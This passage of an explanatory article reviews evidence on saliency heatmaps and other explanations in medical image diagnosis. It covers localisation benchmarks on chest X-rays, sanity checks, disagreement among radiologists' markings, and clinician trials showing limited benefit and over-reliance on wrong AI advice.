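Experts were rare in the studies Müller reviewed, but research with clinicians has since grown quickly. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, almost half of them published in 2025. Most used methods that score pixels or regions, and Grad-CAM was the most common. About two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers rated around 60 per cent of the studies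 at high risk of bias, partly because they gave this rating to every study with fewer than ten clinicians.

### Finding the abnormality

Many medical papers use heatmaps to show where disease is, although the methods were not designed for this. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. Annotators had outlined each pneumothorax (a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall) in one collection and drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia in the other. The researchers trained networks to predict only whether the condition was present, then compared the heatmaps with the annotators' markings.

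Their score combines precision, the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marking, and recall, the share of the marking that the highlighted pixels cover. If a marking has 1,000 pixels and a map's top 2,000 pixels include 600 of them, precision is 0.3 and recall is 0.6. Lowering the threshold highlights more pixels, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect map and roughly the share of the image that the marking covers for a random map, so large boxes are easier to match than thin outlines.

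| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (integrated gradients with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the markings on other X-rays | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the condition | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row is the most damaging. For this row, Arun and colleagues averaged all the markings in the training and validation sets into a single picture and used it for every patient. This picture shows where the condition tends to occur but contains no information about the individual X-ray. Only XRAI, which highlights connected regions, did significantly better. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average picture, and the other four methods were worse.

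The networks in the last row had an advantage because they were trained on the markings themselves. This makes the comparison an unfair test of explanations, though it can still reasonably guide a hospital. Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network if the aim is to find the abnormality.

A 2022 study led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from X-rays, including lung lesions and enlarged heart structures. The heatmaps were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating the abnormality, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM was the best of the seven, but its maps still differed significantly from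 the human benchmark.

Scans made up of many slices are harder still, because the map has to highlight the right slice as well as the right place within it. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. He judged that 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core. He was the only reader, and the paper was promoting a rival method, but with zero out of 150, a second reader would be unlikely to reach a very different result.

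Heatmaps have done better on photographs of the retina. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a 2025 paper on diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes), uses integrated gradients and guided backpropagation for comparison because earlier work had found them good at identifying the lesions that doctors recognise. The early signs of the disease are small spots, and a method that responds to fine detail and sharp edges may be better at highlighting these than a faint change across part of a lung. The chest X-ray results therefore may not hold for every kind of medical image.

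### A poor match can be the map's fault or the model's

Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest tube to drain the air, so a network can learn to report a pneumothorax whenever it detects a tube. Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the annotators' outline. They give a similar example for pneumonia. Low lung volumes and a portable X-ray suggest that the patient is in hospital, which makes pneumonia more likely, but a box around the infected area would not include these clues.

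Suppose one network relies on the edge of the collapsed lung and another on the tube. A faithful map of the second network highlights the tube and gets a poor score. An unfaithful map of the first might also highlight the tube and get the same score. The hospital should replace the classifier if the map is faithful, and the attribution method if it isn't. To find out which is the case, someone has to edit out the tube and check whether the prediction changes, as researchers did with the copyright tag.

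Arun and colleagues also replaced the networks' weights with random numbers, as in the sanity checks, but they passed a method if its maps from the trained and random networks were less alike than the trained network's maps of two different X-rays. By this standard, guided backpropagation passed on both collections, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. XRAI, the method that located disease best, failed on both and seemed to depend least on what the network had learned.

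The localisation scores complicate both verdicts. XRAI's maps matched the markings significantly less well when the weights were random, so they must have depended on training to some extent. Guided backpropagation's maps changed enough to pass the test, but they located pneumonia about as well with random weights as with trained ones.

Another test compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same X-rays from different random starting points. On the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, the two networks' XRAI maps for pneumothorax scored 0.643 and their SmoothGrad maps scored 0.176. Outlines from two networks trained to locate the condition scored 0.976. Faithful maps should differ if two classifiers reach the same answer in different ways, but a radiologist would still have good reason to be uneasy if a software update moved the highlighted area while the diagnosis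 stayed the same.

The markings that heatmaps are scored against are also less reliable than the scores suggest. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) studied a group of inherited muscle diseases that show up as bright areas on MRI scans. They asked seven radiologists to mark the affected areas on five images that a senior radiologist had already marked. One score was the share of a map's total relevance that fell inside a marking. For the fifth image, the map scored 0.80 against the senior radiologist's marking, but between 0 and 0.84 against the other seven. The map was the same each time, so the scores differed only because the radiologists marked different areas.

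A second score measures how much of the reference area the top-ranked pixels cover. The maps scored higher on average than five of the seven radiologists. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues take this as a sign that the map isolates the most critical pixels better than most of the radiologists, but the radiologists may have marked smaller areas. For example, 97 per cent of one radiologist's markings lay inside the reference areas but covered only about a quarter of those areas.

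The paper also cites Jin and colleagues, who argue, like critics of the tests with annotators' boxes, that human markings can't show whether a map is faithful. But a radiologist wants to know where the disease is, so a map that correctly shows the model relied on a chest tube is a distraction to her, though it would be a valuable discovery for a developer.

### Diagnoses with and without maps

In the best-known early trial with specialists, Sayres and colleagues (2019) had ophthalmologists grade retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy without assistance, with a network's predictions, or with both predictions and integrated gradients maps. Later papers summarise the result differently. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* states that grading was more accurate with predictions and heatmaps than with predictions alone or no assistance. Arun and colleagues cite the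 trial as showing that the maps added nothing to the predictions.

One detail in the more favourable account matters more than the overall average. Assistance made grading less accurate for patients without retinopathy. Any mistake about a healthy eye means reporting disease that isn't there, so the doctors overdiagnosed. How far this matters depends on who the patients are. If $q$ is the share of patients with the disease, $g$ is the gain in accuracy for them and $l$ is the loss for healthy patients, the overall change is

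$$\Delta = q\,g - (1-q)\,l$$

Suppose assistance raises accuracy by 5 percentage points for patients with retinopathy and lowers it by 5 points for those without. Overall accuracy would stay the same in a test set where half the patients have retinopathy, but fall by 4 points in a screening programme where one in ten has it. A trial with many diseased eyes can therefore make assistance look better than it would be in a clinic where most people are healthy.

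In the same account, grading with assistance took the doctors longer at first but became faster as they got used to it. Their confidence rose, especially when they saw both predictions and heatmaps. This would be welcome when their grades were correct, but it would make a false alarm harder to catch.

A trial with neurosurgeons separates the effect of the maps from the effect of the predictions more clearly. Ud Din and colleagues count it among the few studies with a low risk of bias. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three stages:

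| What the neurosurgeons saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The scan | 82.5% |
| The scan and the network's prediction | 87.7% |
| The scan, the prediction and a SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

The prediction raised the surgeons' accuracy by 5.2 points, and the map raised it by a further 0.8, which was not statistically significant. Each surgeon read 25 scans, so the gain from the map amounts to one more correct diagnosis for every five surgeons. Because the surgeons saw the map last, even this small gain might have come from looking at the scan again.

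The review nevertheless counts this trial as one in which explanations improved decisions, because it compares the final 88.5 per cent with the 82.5 per cent that surgeons achieved without AI. Of the 34 studies that directly measured effects on decisions, the review reports positive effects in 23. Some of these studies compared AI predictions accompanied by explanations with no AI predictions, so the total overstates how often the explanations themselves helped.

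Explanations can also have no effect on doctors. In the review's only study of a system in live clinical use, 45 emergency physicians received a network's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients. The network was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have had no time to study the maps, or they may have already made up their minds. Either way, a laboratory experiment in which participants must look at every map can't predict how doctors will use the maps on a busy ward.

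In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy, but did not affect their trust.

The format of the explanation also matters. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, describe an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) in which doctors received AI advice on X-rays. Some doctors received local explanations, which pointed to features of the image, while others received global explanations based on prototypes. Doctors with local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the advice, but were largely unaware of the influence.

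This is a success for showing doctors where to look, but doctors who become more receptive to advice without noticing may also accept wrong advice more readily. The comparison with prototypes does not show how much a local explanation adds to a prediction alone.

Kraft and colleagues cite research by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced experts did not benefit significantly. A beginner may not know which part of an image matters, but an expert has usually looked there already. Similarly, in the lay studies, heatmaps were more useful for teaching people where to look than for helping them with objects they already knew.

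Networks with built-in explanations have also had some success. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports these benefits from a test in which clinicians graded sets of 60 retinal photographs, of which the network had classified 45 correctly and 15 wrongly. So many errors make the test harder than one in which clinicians would nearly always be right to agree with the network. Built-in explanations also needn't make a network much less accurate. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) presents a chest X-ray classifier that uses patches of the image to explain its classifications. On ten conditions, the classifier scored 0.907 out of 1 at ranking patients with a condition above patients without it, compared with 0.908 for a standard network.

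### When the model is wrong

Ud Din and colleagues found several studies in which explanations improved diagnoses when the model was right and made them worse when it was wrong. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians against the model's errors. Two found that explanations protected them, two found that explanations did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

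In one of the unfavourable studies, clinicians went along with the system in 86 per cent of cases, even though the researchers had chosen cases it had misclassified. That study used feature scores and decision trees, so the figure isn't specific to heatmaps. The study with mixed results used a prototype network, whose explanations raised clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. The study that found no effect used Grad-CAM maps.

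In both favourable studies, the researchers had designed the explanations to make clinicians think twice. One study deliberately added friction to using the system, and the other set opposing explanations against each other, as in a court case. An ordinary heatmap does neither, since it presents the evidence for a label the system has already chosen.

Twenty-four of 33 studies found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence, and 25 of 33 found that clinicians understood them better. But these results are mostly clinicians' own ratings. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists rated how well they understood six kinds of explanation, and their ratings often differed from their actual understanding.

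Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people, 15 per cent of them medical students. Each participant saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for every type of explanation. Across all types, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most wrong answers, but even the most popular explanation was followed by a false diagnosis in 32 per cent of cases and a partly false one in another 20 per cent.

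Each type of explanation was tested with only one wrong diagnosis, so the difference between heatmaps and other explanations may partly reflect how hard the images were. The average across all types shows that medically trained people often failed to notice that the AI was wrong when they were given these explanations, but not whether the explanations made them more gullible.

### What clinicians think of the maps

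In the same survey, 88 per cent of participants agreed that an AI system should explain its diagnoses, but most found that heatmaps did this badly. They rated each format from 1 to 5:

| | No explanation | Heatmap | Box around the finding | Box and written report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.24 | 2.73 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Complete | 1.85 | 2.03 | 2.91 | 3.91 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.64 | 2.06 | 3.36 | 3.82 |
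| Usable in practice | 2.64 | 2.42 | 3.55 | 3.88 |

Heatmaps scored lower than no explanation on every measure except completeness. Participants may have preferred boxes and written reports because they are familiar, since doctors draw similar marks themselves and radiologists write reports every day. Neither format is necessarily more faithful to the model, and a fluent report could be unrelated to how the network reached its diagnosis. Wagner and Schlippe measured which explanations clinicians would like to receive, not which would help them recognize when the model is wrong.

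Other clinicians have rated heatmaps more favorably. Ud Din and colleagues' review includes a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly. But guided backpropagation located pneumonia about as well with random weights as with trained ones, so high ratings are weak evidence that its maps reflect what a network has learned.

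The seven radiologists in the myopathy study were much more critical. They said the maps were too broad, highlighted areas outside the muscles, and lacked the colour symmetry they expected. None of them agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

Yet the network correctly classified about 95 per cent of images from patients it had not been trained on. If the radiologists would really have refused to use it, the maps may have contributed to what Lee and See call disuse, the rejection of a capable machine. The study can't confirm this because it had no group that saw the predictions without maps. The question was also ambiguous, since it was meant to measure trust in the explanations but the possible answers referred to trust in the model.

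The distrust of the maps themselves was probably justified. Blurring the regions that the maps ranked highest changed the network's output by almost the same amount as blurring the lowest-ranked regions. Either the network could use plenty of other evidence in the image, or the maps had not found what it relied on.

Clinicians may follow AI advice even when they say they distrust it. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. A survey can therefore underestimate how much clinicians rely on a system as easily as it can overestimate how well they understand it.

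### A few points, after a first look

Clinicians who work with an overlay for longer can say more precisely what they want from it. In *Co-Annotator*, Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026) built a system for trainee eye doctors who diagnose wet macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the central retina. They recorded where specialists looked on retinal scans and trained the network to attend to similar places. Its coloured overlay therefore differs from the early heatmaps by showing roughly where an expert would look, as well as where the network attends.

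Ten trainees read scans without the overlay, then with it, then without it again. With the overlay, they were no faster and no more accurate. In the final round, they spent 14.4 seconds on each eye, compared with 20.0 in the first. They may have learned where to look, but practice could also explain the faster reading. Their gaze moved slightly further from the highlighted areas during and after the guided round, which makes it harder to argue that the overlay taught them to look at scans as experts do.

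In a second experiment, eight trainees received both the overlay and an editable draft of their written findings. Their rate of correct diagnoses rose from 3.40 to 4.76 per minute. Most of this gain probably came from the draft, because trainees spent 4.8 seconds less per eye editing comments, while total time per eye fell by only 3.9 seconds. The time they needed to reach a diagnosis rose from 10.8 to 13.3 seconds, though not significantly.

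The trainees' comments explain why the overlay didn't speed them up. Many switched it off, formed their own opinion from the plain scan and then used the overlay as a check. They found the broad patches of colour distracting, and one asked for "2 or 3 main points of interest" instead. Another said they could already see that the highlighted spot was abnormal and that "Just telling me where to look isn't enough". Others wanted a reason beside each highlight, such as the suspected type of fluid.

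These requests address different weaknesses. Fewer, more precise points would make the overlay quicker to read, but a precise point can still be unfaithful. Unlike a patch of colour, a named finding, such as fluid beneath the retina, gives the doctor a claim she can check against the scan. Another way to provide the missing information is to show edited versions of the image that would have changed the network's answer. In the largest experiment in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 118 participants rated these above LIME and LRP for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't experts, so it is uncertain whether clinicians would agree.

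Looking at the plain image first also protects the doctor's independent judgement. Kraft and colleagues tested this order with eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. When the professionals used the AI to check their finished work, those who could see its confidence and the signals behind its predictions did about 30 per cent better at identifying individual awakenings than those who saw only its answers. The recordings aren't images, and the display contained more than relevance scores, so we can't attribute the improvement to heatmaps alone. Using the AI only to check finished work took longer, and most of the professionals preferred to have its help from the start.
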